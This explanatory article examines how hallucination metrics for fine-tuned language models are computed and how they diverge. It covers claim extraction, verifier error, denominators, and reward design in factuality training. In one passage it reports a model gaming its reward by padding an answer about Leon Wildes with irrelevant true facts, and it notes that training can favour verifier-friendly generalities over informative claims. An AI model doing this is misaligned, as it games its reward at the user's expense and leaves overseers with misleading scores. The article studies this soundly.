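# Measuring hallucination in fine-tuned language models: several metrics or a single score

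## What do hallucination metrics count?

In research on language models, a hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false or has no basis, though it often reads as fluently as the rest. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a statement that does not agree with established world knowledge or with the context the user supplied.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. It treats agreement with the outside world separately, as factuality. In the paper's example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is wrong because Paris has hosted the Games since, but it matches the training data, so it isn't a hallucination under this definition. Outsiders can rarely search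 a model's training data, though, and most metrics instead check the output against Wikipedia or a web search. Under the narrower definition, those metrics measure factuality, although people who fine-tune models mostly call the result a hallucination rate.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to some purpose. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses "base model" to mean the model at the start of that training, regardless of any earlier training, so a finished chat model can also be a base model.

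Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, which makes it more likely to produce similar ones. The examples may come from people or from the model itself. Chen and colleagues, for instance, sampled ten answers to each training question and kept the one with the largest share of claims supported by web evidence.

Preference optimisation trains a model on judgements about which answers are better. These typically compare two answers to the same question, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), does not need the separate reward model that earlier preference training required, as Huang and Chen (2024) note in *FactAlign*.

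In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, each answer is scored with a reward, and the model is adjusted to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward has usually stood in for human preference, but Chen and colleagues based theirs partly on an automatic factuality score, so a metric for measuring factuality became part of the training target.

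Any of these can change how long a model's answers are, how often it declines to answer, and how much of what it writes is true. The metrics are sensitive to all three changes, but in different ways.

### Extracting and verifying claims

Most current metrics for long answers use the same steps. A program, usually a language model, splits the answer into claims, which are short statements that can each be checked separately. A search step collects evidence for each claim from a chosen source. A verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with the evidence and labels it, for instance as supported or not. The score is a ratio of label counts, such as the share of claims labeled as supported.

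Some metrics split responses into individual claims because a single sentence can contain both supported and unsupported material. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported material. For programming questions, Ravichander and colleagues treat each imported software package as a claim and look it up in the Python Package Index. For citations, they look up the title of each reference in an academic search engine.

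Most later metrics derive from FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced. They asked models for biographies of 183 people and used Wikipedia as the evidence. Human annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims, and a second group labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant to the question. This cost about $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages and prompts a language model to judge whether each claim is true or false. For each of the three models they tested, the best automatic variant came within two points of the human score. FActScore measures whether a named source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true, so a different source could give a different label. Huang and Chen make the same point about their own verifier, whose labels record agreement with Wikipedia and not whether a claim is "globally true".

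SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended the method beyond biographies by replacing Wikipedia with Google Search. FActScore's splitter works on one sentence at a time and leaves pronouns unchanged, so it can produce a claim that begins "His notable film credits include". A verifier that reads only that person's Wikipedia article can still check such a claim, but the claim is useless as a web query. SAFE therefore rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, then asks a model whether it is relevant enough to check. SAFE also introduced F1@K, a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. Huang and Chen built a similar evaluator, in which a model writes a query, reads three passages and may search once more before it decides. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, but its counts of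 unsupported claims correlated at only 0.82, which is a little worrying because unsupported claims are the ones that matter for hallucination.

In *VERISCORE*, published the same year, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected that both earlier metrics try to verify everything, including statements such as "I am 1000% better" that no search could settle. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Its extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, which removes the need for SAFE's rewriting step. VeriScore then submits each claim to Google as a query, and its verifier reads up to ten results. When three raters compared the claim lists from the two methods, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Song and colleagues also ran SAFE's relevance check on five texts and found that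 it discarded 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the discarded claims were relevant.

In the VeriScore study, human annotators could label a claim supported, contradicted or inconclusive. They marked only 9 of 320 claims as contradicted, and Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one label, "unsupported". A standard VeriScore run therefore gives the rate of unsupported claims but cannot show how many of them are false. Other verifiers keep such labels separate. The one in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels claims as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual.

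These metrics are still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main metric, and *ElementCheck* (2026) uses SAFE and VeriScore as baselines. Much of the newer work tries to make such metrics faster. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains one small model to extract and verify the claims in roughly a single pass, and Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's running time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

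Machine-extracted claims are mostly faithful to the answers they come from, but the list as a whole often changes when the extraction is repeated. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One misreported the answer it came from, and 13 more made no sense without their context. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice over the same answers and got identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. The length of the claim list is the denominator of nearly every rate below.

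A score also depends on how much information counts as one claim. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" as one claim with three parts, all of which need support. A FActScore-style method would probably split it into three claims. If the year were wrong, VeriScore would record zero supported claims out of one, while the FActScore-style method might record two out of three.

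### The measures and their denominators

For a single answer, let $T$ be the number of claims. The verifier sorts them into $S$ supported claims, $C$ contradicted claims, which the evidence shows to be false, and $U$ unconfirmed claims, for which it finds neither backing nor contradiction. Then $T = S + U + C$, and the basic measures are these:

| Measure | Formula | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | $S/T$ | claims in the answer |
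| Unsupported-claim rate | $(U+C)/T = 1 - S/T$ | claims in the answer |
| Factual error rate | $C/T$ | claims in the answer |
| Detail level | $S$ | none (a count per answer) |
| Errors per answer | sum of $C$ over all answers ÷ number of answers | answers given |
| Share of answers with any error | answers with $C \geq 1$ ÷ number of answers | answers given |
| Abstention rate | questions declined ÷ questions asked | all questions |
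| Win rate | prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer ÷ prompts compared | prompts compared |

The metric names in the literature do not correspond exactly to this table. The "hallucination score" of Ravichander and colleagues is an unsupported-claim rate, and so is the "hallucination rate" of Chen and colleagues, who compute it as one minus precision. Both count claims that nobody could confirm the same way as false ones, so a reader who sees that a model's hallucination rate fell cannot tell from the name whether the model made fewer false claims.

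Precision is one minus the unsupported-claim rate, so when one rises, the other falls by the same amount. The factual error rate has the same denominator but leaves unconfirmed claims out of its numerator, so it can rise while the unsupported-claim rate falls, provided that the number of unconfirmed claims drops enough.

When answers get longer, the number of unsupported claims per answer can rise even if the rate per claim stays the same. Min and colleagues measured two families of chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna, both fine-tuned from the same LLaMA models. On biographies, the 7-billion-parameter versions had nearly the same precision, with around 40% of claims supported. But Vicuna made about 46 claims per answer and Alpaca about 17, so Vicuna made roughly 27 unsupported claims per biography and Alpaca 10. Vicuna also made far more supported claims. Precision alone doesn't show these differences,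 so Min and colleagues recommend reporting the average number of claims and the share of abstentions next to the score.

The share of answers with any error is even more sensitive to length. Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer of 8 claims then has about a 34% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer of 20 claims about a 64% chance, although each claim is equally reliable. Min and colleagues found that precision drops in the later parts of a biography, so longer real answers probably do worse than this.

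*FactBench* (2024) uses a compromise between a rate and a count. Its hallucination score divides a tally of the incorrect and inconclusive claims by the square root of the total number of claims, to keep correct claims in a long answer from masking its errors. If an answer has twice as many claims with the same mix of labels, its score is worse by a factor of about 1.4, whereas a per-claim rate would not change and a per-answer count would double.

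Even with a fixed formula, one can either pool the claims from all answers and take one ratio, or compute the ratio for each answer and then average. FActScore and VeriScore both average over answers, which gives a three-claim answer the same weight as a fifty-claim one. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, the base model averaged 27.6 claims per biography, of which 12.0 had support. Pooling those claims gives a precision of 43%, but they report 35%, averaged over answers. The gap presumably arises because the longer claim lists in that test had better support than the short ones, and because an answer with no claims scored zero.

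The way a metric scores answers that contain no claims can dominate a result. FAITH, one of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt, produced a model that averaged only a tenth of a claim per answer to open-ended instructions. The same outputs had a precision of 0.101 when claimless answers were scored as zero and 0.781 when those answers were left out of the average.

Irrelevant claims raise a similar problem, because FActScore keeps them in the denominator, where they lower precision without being false. Calculating from the published label shares, removing these claims raises ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to about 65%, and that of PerplexityAI, a search engine that tended to copy irrelevant search results, from 71.5% to about 85%. FActScore and the hallucination score in *HALoGEN* both leave out questions that the model declined, so these rates describe only the questions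 it answered and mean little without the abstention rate.

The win rate counts preferences between whole answers, not individual claims. Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o the fine-tuned model's answer and the base model's answer to the same prompt and asked which was better. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference between the two models. GPT-4o's choices depend on relevance, style and completeness as well as accuracy, in proportions that nobody sets explicitly, and they also reflect its own biases.

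### One question, two answers

A hypothetical example shows how far these measures can diverge. A base model answers a factual question with 20 claims, and the verifier finds support for 12, contradicts 3 and cannot settle the other 5. After fine-tuning, the model answers the same question with 8 claims, of which 6 are supported and 2 are false.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 8 |
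| Supported claims (detail level) | 12 | 6 |
| Unconfirmed claims | 5 | 0 |
| False claims (errors per answer) | 3 | 2 |
| Factual precision | 60% | 75% |
| Unsupported-claim rate | 40% | 25% |
| Factual error rate | 15% | 25% |
| Answer contains an error | yes | yes |

The model's unsupported-claim rate improved from 40% to 25%, but its factual error rate worsened from 15% to 25%. The new answer contains 2 false statements instead of 3, but the reader also learns half as much, since the supported claims drop from 12 to 6. The share of answers with any error stays the same because both answers contain errors. Using the square-root denominator for the false claims alone gives a score that barely changes, from 0.67 to 0.71.

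Fine-tuning removed all 5 unconfirmed claims, half of the supported ones and only a third of the false ones. The two metrics diverge because the unsupported-claim rate counts unconfirmed claims as errors, while the factual error rate includes them only in its denominator. Removing them therefore lowers the first rate and raises the second. Whether the share of false statements rose or fell depends on what those 5 claims were. If all of them were true, it rose from 15% to 25%. If all of them were false, it fell from 40% to 25%, and the base model only appeared better because the verifier failed to find the contradicting evidence.

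A judge might prefer either answer, since the first covers more ground and the second is shorter and makes only claims that a quick search can confirm or refute. Using the same two answers and labels, a developer who publishes only the unsupported-claim rate would report a 15-point fall in hallucination, while one who publishes only the factual error rate would report a 10-point rise. Which rate should decide whether the fine-tuning helped?

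## Why is an unsupported claim not the same as a false one?

Neither rate alone shows how many claims are false. The unsupported-claim rate depends on what evidence the verifier found, and the factual error rate leaves out every false claim that the search failed to expose. To judge how far to trust either rate, it helps to ask separately whether the user's document supports a claim, whether any evidence the verifier retrieved supports it, and whether it is true.

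### Supplied documents, retrieved evidence and truth

In an example from Bang and colleagues, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document. Bang and colleagues call a mismatch with the input an intrinsic hallucination. They call a mismatch with the training data, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, an extrinsic hallucination. Fine-tuning the model to follow supplied documents more closely would make it answer "Mars", which would lower its rate of intrinsic hallucination but raise its factual error rate.

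A source can exist without backing the claim attached to it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and instructed models to cite sources for their factual claims. Outside programming, their judge opens the cited source, including PDFs, and checks separately whether it exists and whether it backs the claim. One model cited the paper on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, for the claim that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation was correct, but SimpleQA's questions were meant to have answers that do not change over time.

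This kind of failure was far more common than an invented source. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with thinking got the reference wrong in 28.1% of claims and the content wrong in 73.8%. Web search cut reference failures to 6.4%, but content failures only to 51.6%. For Claude Opus 4.5, search cut reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. Newer models may do better, but a verifier that only checks whether the source exists would miss most of these failures. Some of the failed claims may be true, since a cited paper can omit a detail that another paper confirms. Fan and colleagues still count them as hallucinations because they define hallucination as a lack of grounding.

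Researchers disagree about how to treat claims that nobody has confirmed or refuted. Under the grading rules in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a correct detail missing from the reference answer is not a hallucination. To count as one, a claim has to contradict the reference or the rest of the answer, or get a specific checkable detail wrong. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses one prompt for claims that reliable evidence shows to be false and another for invented or unverifiable claims. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) counts any unhedged statement that a human expert judges "unverified". An answer full of true but obscure details could therefore pass under the first definition and fail under the last.

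How much this distinction matters depends on how many claims are neither supported nor shown to be false. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) evaluated 85,022 claims, of which 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 were unverifiable. The unsupported-claim rate was therefore 9.1% and the factual error rate 6.5%, so a bit over a quarter of the unsupported claims were unconfirmed rather than false. The proportions differed between the paper's two question sets. In the VeriScore study, annotators could show hardly any claims to be false, so unconfirmed claims presumably made up most of the unsupported ones.

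### What the search can find

A verifier can confirm only what its search finds. Fan and colleagues note that the search service behind SAFE returns short snippets, not whole pages. SAFE may therefore reject a true claim if the support is in a table, a footnote or a later section, and it may accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous. On more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, SAFE agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 81.8% of content judgements, while the full-text judge agreed with it on 87.9%. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The difference between the two programs is only about seven claims, but it favours the full-text judge, as one would expect.

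Amatya and colleagues directly tested how the evidence source affects the score. They trained one base model with five published factuality methods, none of which clearly beat the base model, and scored the resulting biographies with VeriScore's web search. They then used the same verifier to check the same claims against each person's article in a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia. The base model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and precision fell by about twenty points for every method that produced long answers.

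The claims were as true as before. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. Most of the drop in support is therefore probably due to information that encyclopedia articles leave out. Some of it may be due to the search within each article, which matched keywords against 25-word passages.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the evidence source. With web evidence, two fine-tuned models scored slightly below the base model: FLAME, which learns from the model's own answers ranked by precision, and FactGRPO, the reinforcement-learning method of Chen and colleagues. With Wikipedia, both scored above it, and for FactGRPO the difference was statistically significant. KnowRL, a reinforcement-learning method built for short questions, was significantly worse than the base model under both sources.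 A developer would therefore have reported that FactGRPO improved precision if they had used Wikipedia, but not if they had used web search. The training may have moved the model towards the kind of fact that encyclopedias record, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

Even when the search finds the right page, the verifier can misread it. Amatya and colleagues therefore audited VeriScore by hand. Two of the authors independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from the base model and 50 from each of the five trained ones, without seeing the automatic labels. VeriScore had marked half of the claims as supported and half as unsupported. For each claim, they read up to ten web results and chose "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell". The analysis counted "cannot tell" as unsupported, as the verifier does.

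The annotators agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled, which left 203 claims with a consensus. Among those, VeriScore's verdict matched the consensus for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The annotators found support for about a third of the claims that VeriScore had marked as unsupported.

These two figures allow a rough correction. Let $P$ be the reported precision. The verifier accepted a share $P$ of the claims, and 97% of those have support. It rejected the remaining $1 - P$, and 35% of those have support as well. So

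$$\text{corrected share} = 0.97P + 0.35(1 - P) = 0.35 + 0.62P.$$

The base model's reported precision of 0.35 on biographies becomes about 0.57. If we treat support as truth, an estimated 57% or so of its claims are true, and the unsupported-claim rate drops from 65% to 43%.

If the same two percentages applied to every model, the correction would never change a ranking. It would only shrink differences, so that a reported gain of five points became about three. But the percentages may differ between models. Suppose that a fine-tuned version (invented for this example) has a reported precision of 0.40. The verifier is again right about 97% of the claims it accepts, but now it is right about 80% of those it rejects. The corrected share is then $0.97 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.60$, or about 0.51. Per 100 claims, the two models compare as follows:

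| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and supported | 34 | 39 |
| Accepted, but not supported | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected, but supported | 23 | 12 |
| Rejected, and not supported | 42 | 48 |
| Reported precision | 35% | 40% |
| Corrected share | 57% | 51% |

The developer would report a five-point gain for a model that had become six points worse. In the table, the verifier recognises 34 of the base model's 57 supported claims (60%) and 39 of the fine-tuned model's 51 (76%). The fine-tuned model makes fewer supported claims, but they are easier to check. Training against a verifier could plausibly cause this, because it rewards replacing an obscure true detail with a well-documented one, or with a general statement that any search will confirm. With a reported precision of 0.40, the gain disappears once 70% of the verifier's rejections are correct, only five points above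 the audited figure.

The audit is much too small to rule this out. Based on the published agreement figures, VeriScore rejected about 80 of the 203 consensus claims, or about 13 per model. With 80 claims, the 65% figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the base model's corrected share could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.63. Thirteen claims are too few to tell whether VeriScore's rejections are right 65% or 80% of the time for a given model.

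There is also a choice about which error rates to carry over from one model to another. The standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, starts from how the verifier treats supported and unsupported claims, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out. Let $\theta$ be the real share of supported claims, $q_1$ the probability that the verifier accepts a supported claim, and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects an unsupported one. The reported precision mixes correct and mistaken acceptances:

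$$P = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{P + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For the base model in the table, $q_1$ is about 0.60 and $q_0$ about 0.98. If a fine-tuned model with a reported precision of 0.40 had the same values, its corrected share would be about 0.65. The first formula, with the audit's 97% and 65%, gives 0.60. So after correction with the same audit, a reported gain of five points becomes three points or almost nine, depending on which error rates stay constant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing $q_0$ and $q_1$ across models requires the judge to behave the same way on each, and that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in $q_0$ and $q_1$. If fine-tuning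 changes $q_1$, as it does in the invented example, these methods help only if someone has labelled claims from both models.

The audit has other limits besides its size. The annotators had to judge whether the evidence backed a claim without using their own knowledge or searching further. A true claim therefore counted as unsupported if the ten results did not cover it, and a false claim copied from a mistaken web page could count as supported. The consensus figures leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the harder ones. The sample was also balanced between relevant and irrelevant claims, though real answers may contain them in other proportions, and it pooled biographies with answers to general instructions. I read 0.57 as a sign that VeriScore's precision is too low for this base model, not as a measurement of how much of its output is true. Amatya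 and colleagues likewise conclude that the reported precision is "if anything, an underestimate".

### Do other metrics agree?

Other kinds of metric do not resolve the question. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types, ranging from word overlap with a reference text to trained classifiers and a GPT-4 judge, and found weak or no rank correlation between most pairs of metrics. The comparison used four datasets of questions and conversations. Answers for two of them were generated by 37 models from five families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, while the other two had existing answers already labelled for hallucination.

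Some disagreement between the metrics is unsurprising because overlap with a reference, support from a document and truth are different things. Their performance against the labels is more worrying. Among the metrics that give yes-or-no verdicts, the GPT-4 judge did best on average, with a weighted F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are bad with the share of bad answers that are flagged.) Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three sets of conversations but only 0.49 and 0.53 on the two subsets of another benchmark. A third metric, a consistency evaluator, labelled 3,804 of 3,805 responses in one set as hallucinated. Because most of them were, it scored 0.74 there, above GPT-4's 0.71.

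The GPT-4 judge's results also count both unsupported and false claims as hallucinations. On three of the four datasets, the judge is instructed to choose which of several descriptions fits the answer. Kulkarni and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it contradicts the reference, or if it contains everything in the reference plus further details consistent with it. A model that learned to add true details would score worse under this rule.

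The choice of metric also affected comparisons of models before and after training. Kulkarni and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, which had learned from examples to follow requests. On one dialogue dataset, scores from GPT-4 and Critic differed significantly between the two, but scores for similarity to the source text did not. The study did not test fine-tuning aimed at reducing hallucination, so it shows only that metrics can give conflicting results about the effect of training, not how often they would for that kind of fine-tuning.

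### Ranking by claim and by answer

Two metrics that use the same labels can also rank models differently if one measures the share of claims that are false and the other measures the share of answers that contain an error. Suppose one model writes 20 claims per answer, each with a 4% chance of being false, and another writes 6, each with an 8% chance. If errors are independent, about 56% of the first model's answers contain an error, against 39% of the second's, so the first model ranks worse per answer even though a smaller share of its claims are false.

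Published results show large gaps between claim-level and answer-level hallucination rates. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), which tests systems that retrieve legal documents before answering, one system hallucinated in 9.5% of its claims about European data protection law but in 48.3% of its answers. In *MUCH* (2025), 60.4% of answers contained at least one non-factual claim. Within those answers, the share of non-factual claims ranged from 42.4% for Llama 3.1 to 68.0% for Gemma-3, a difference that an answer-level rate doesn't measure.

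There is less evidence that the ranking of models changes with the metric. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) reports one such change in Icelandic, where a 70-billion-parameter model had the lowest share of hallucinated tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a 32-billion-parameter model had the lowest share of answers with any hallucination. But the classifier used for both figures is probably less reliable in Icelandic than in more widely spoken languages.

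Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a similar disagreement on questions about images. Gemini models had higher answer-level hallucination rates than GPT models, but judging by claim-level rates, they did not seem much more prone to fabrication. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to Gemini's longer answers. Even so, the answer-level metric matched human judgements more often (74% of the time) than the two claim-level metrics did (64% and 62%).

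### How fine-tuning changes the mix

Let $V$ be the unsupported-claim rate and $f$ the share of unsupported claims that are false. The factual error rate is $E = fV$, so it rises if $f$ grows by a larger factor than $V$ shrinks. In the earlier example, where the answers had 20 and 8 claims, $f$ rose from 3/8 to 1.

Training could raise or lower $f$. A reward based on precision penalises false and unconfirmed claims equally, so dropping an obscure truth improves the reward as much as dropping an error. If the model can recognise and avoid obscure claims more easily than false ones, a larger share of its remaining unsupported claims will be false. Fine-tuning on specialist material, such as a company's internal manuals, could instead lower $f$ and raise $V$, because the model might make many true claims that no web search can confirm. However, Bang and colleagues cite evidence that teaching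 a model new facts through fine-tuning can encourage it to hallucinate.

Training can also change how confidently a model states the same content. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) separates unverifiable claims from overclaims, which exaggerate the scope or certainty of a finding. A fine-tuned model that changes "the drug may reduce symptoms" to "the drug reduces symptoms" can turn a supported claim into a false one without changing the answer's subject or length.

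An average can hide a change of this kind. Zhou and colleagues tested several training stages of InternVL3.5, a family of models that take images and text. Between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the 14-billion-parameter model, the hallucination rate fell from 18.5% to 7.0% on "fact" questions but rose from 44.5% to 56.5% on "reference" questions. The average over all knowledge questions rose only from 35.7% to 36.7%. The rate on fact questions fell at all four model sizes they tested, but the rate on reference questions rose by a large amount only in the 14-billion-parameter model. These rates are shares of answers in different question categories, so they illustrate a shift between types of error but don't measure $f$.

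A developer can sometimes rule out a rise in false claims without knowing $f$ for the fine-tuned model. If the verifier accepts only true claims, the model's false claims cannot outnumber its unsupported ones. So if its unsupported-claim rate is lower than the base model's factual error rate, the share of false claims must have fallen. Starting from the figures in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the unsupported-claim rate would have to drop from 9.1% to below 6.5%. In the example with 20 and 8 claims, it would have to drop from 40% to below 15%, but it dropped only to 25%.

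## How do the measures move when a model is trained to be more factual?

Precision nearly always rises when researchers train a model to be more factual and test it themselves. The number of supported claims and the judge's preference may rise or fall, depending mostly on what the training rewards. But when Amatya and colleagues reproduced five published methods, they found hardly any gain even in precision. Few of these studies separate false claims from unconfirmed ones, so most of the evidence concerns the unsupported-claim rate.

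### A reward with three terms

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, to reason at length before answering. They generated 7,000 fact-seeking questions and, using supervised learning, fine-tuned the model on its own most precise answers to 3,000 of them. They then tried two ways of continuing the training on the other 4,000.

The first training method was DPO. Each training pair consisted of two answers to the same question that differed by more than ten points in precision but by no more than about 10% in length. Without the length limit, the model can learn to be brief, because the more precise answer is usually the shorter one. The second was GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each question (here, four) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

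In the notation used earlier, with $S$ supported claims out of $T$, the GRPO reward for an answer is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J,$$

where $J$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the base model and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this also gives the longer of two equally precise answers a higher value. The term is 1/2 for an answer consisting of one true claim and 31/32 for one consisting of 31 true claims. It is 0 for an answer with no claims or with only unsupported claims.

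The second term rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. The third term is meant to keep answers relevant. It uses the base model as a judge. The model writes its own answer and then decides whether that answer or the one being scored is better. Its prompt instructs it not to verify facts, so only the first term measures truth.

The main model used $\lambda = 0$ and $\mu = 0.1$, so it got no explicit reward for detail. Winning the judge's comparison added as much to the reward as ten points of precision.

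### Precision, detail and preference

Chen and colleagues evaluated each model on six sets of questions that call for long answers. They measured precision and supported claims with the original VeriScore, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the base model's. These are the averages over the six sets:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
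| Base model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised precision by 11 points but reduced the number of supported claims in the answers by a quarter, and GPT-4o chose the fine-tuned model's answers about as often as the original's. The win rates of DPO and GRPO differed by almost 17 points, but their precision was within 0.3 points, so a developer who looked only at precision would have had no reason to choose one over the other.

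Factory-Hard, a set of questions chosen because models answer them badly, is an exception to the averages. GRPO produced its largest gain in precision on this set, from 22.2% to 54.8%, and more than doubled the number of supported claims. But Factory-Hard was also the only set on which GPT-4o preferred the base model; the GRPO-trained model's win rate was 47.1%.

GRPO reduced the unsupported-claim rate from 55.0% to 31.9%. By the test at the end of the previous section, this guarantees a fall in the share of false claims only if more than 31.9% of the base model's claims were false, or more than about 58% of its unsupported claims. That seems plausible for an 8-billion-parameter model answering from memory, but VeriScore's labels can't confirm it.

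A pair of answers about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York shows the change more clearly. The base model gave a founder, an exact founding date and a figure of over 170,000 emergency visits a year. Chen and colleagues mark such details as invented. The trained model left out the founder and the number of visits, and added the street address and the hospital's history with insulin coma therapy. It also wrote that the hospital's location made it "easily accessible to a large population", which hardly any evidence could contradict.

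### What happens without the judge

To find out what each term of the reward contributed, Chen and colleagues trained further versions with different weights:

| Reward terms | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
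| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail without the judge gave the highest precision of all. The resulting model made 15 more supported claims per answer than the base model and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. It improved greatly on every claim-level measure but had the worst win rate in the table.

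When asked who Leon Wildes is, the model in an early experiment replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were not readily available, and offered to talk about immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail because VeriScore checks whether claims have support, not whether they answer the question.

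The formula rewards this kind of padding when the model knows little. A short answer with one true claim about Wildes would earn 0.5 from the first term. Adding 30 true statements about immigration law would raise that to 0.97, while the judge's preference would raise the short answer's reward only to 0.6. Padding also helps in more ordinary cases. If 10 of an answer's 20 claims are supported, adding five true but irrelevant statements raises the first term from 0.48 to 0.58, enough to cancel out the judge's entire bonus.

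The judge's term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, which is a little surprising given how easily it can be outweighed. Presumably the four sampled answers to most questions are similar in precision, so 0.1 is enough to decide which of them the training reinforces.

The effect of the detail term is harder to explain. With $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision that comes with it adds about 0.05. Such a small term could act as a tie-breaker, but some of the difference between the second and third rows may be variation between training runs. The published table doesn't include the spread across runs needed to check this.

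The model trained with all three terms and a small weight on detail made 45.6 claims per answer, the same as the base model, so its higher precision can't come from making fewer claims. With more weight on detail, precision stayed about the same, but answers were longer and contained 17.0 unsupported claims each instead of 12.8.

The win rate in this experiment is not an independent check on the reward, because the judge's term in the reward favors nearly the same thing during training. Switching the judge from the small Llama model to GPT-4o gives some protection against overfitting to one model's preferences. Chen and colleagues did not use human ratings because they considered them too expensive, and they acknowledge that training against one verification method may teach a model that method's quirks.

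### Five methods under the same conditions

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt Chen and colleagues' FactGRPO, along with FLAME, KnowRL, FAITH and FactAlign. They first tried to reproduce each published result in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce any of them.

FLAME is the clearest case of two measures moving apart. It uses the model's own answers to fact-seeking questions for supervised fine-tuning, then applies DPO to answers ranked by factual precision. According to the original paper, this makes a model more factual without making it less helpful. Amatya and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-2 70B and compared each with the standard pipeline of supervised fine-tuning and DPO:

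| Training | FActScore on biographies | Win rate against standard pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised fine-tuning | 53.9 | 26.1% |
| Standard supervised fine-tuning and DPO | 51.6 | 50.0% |
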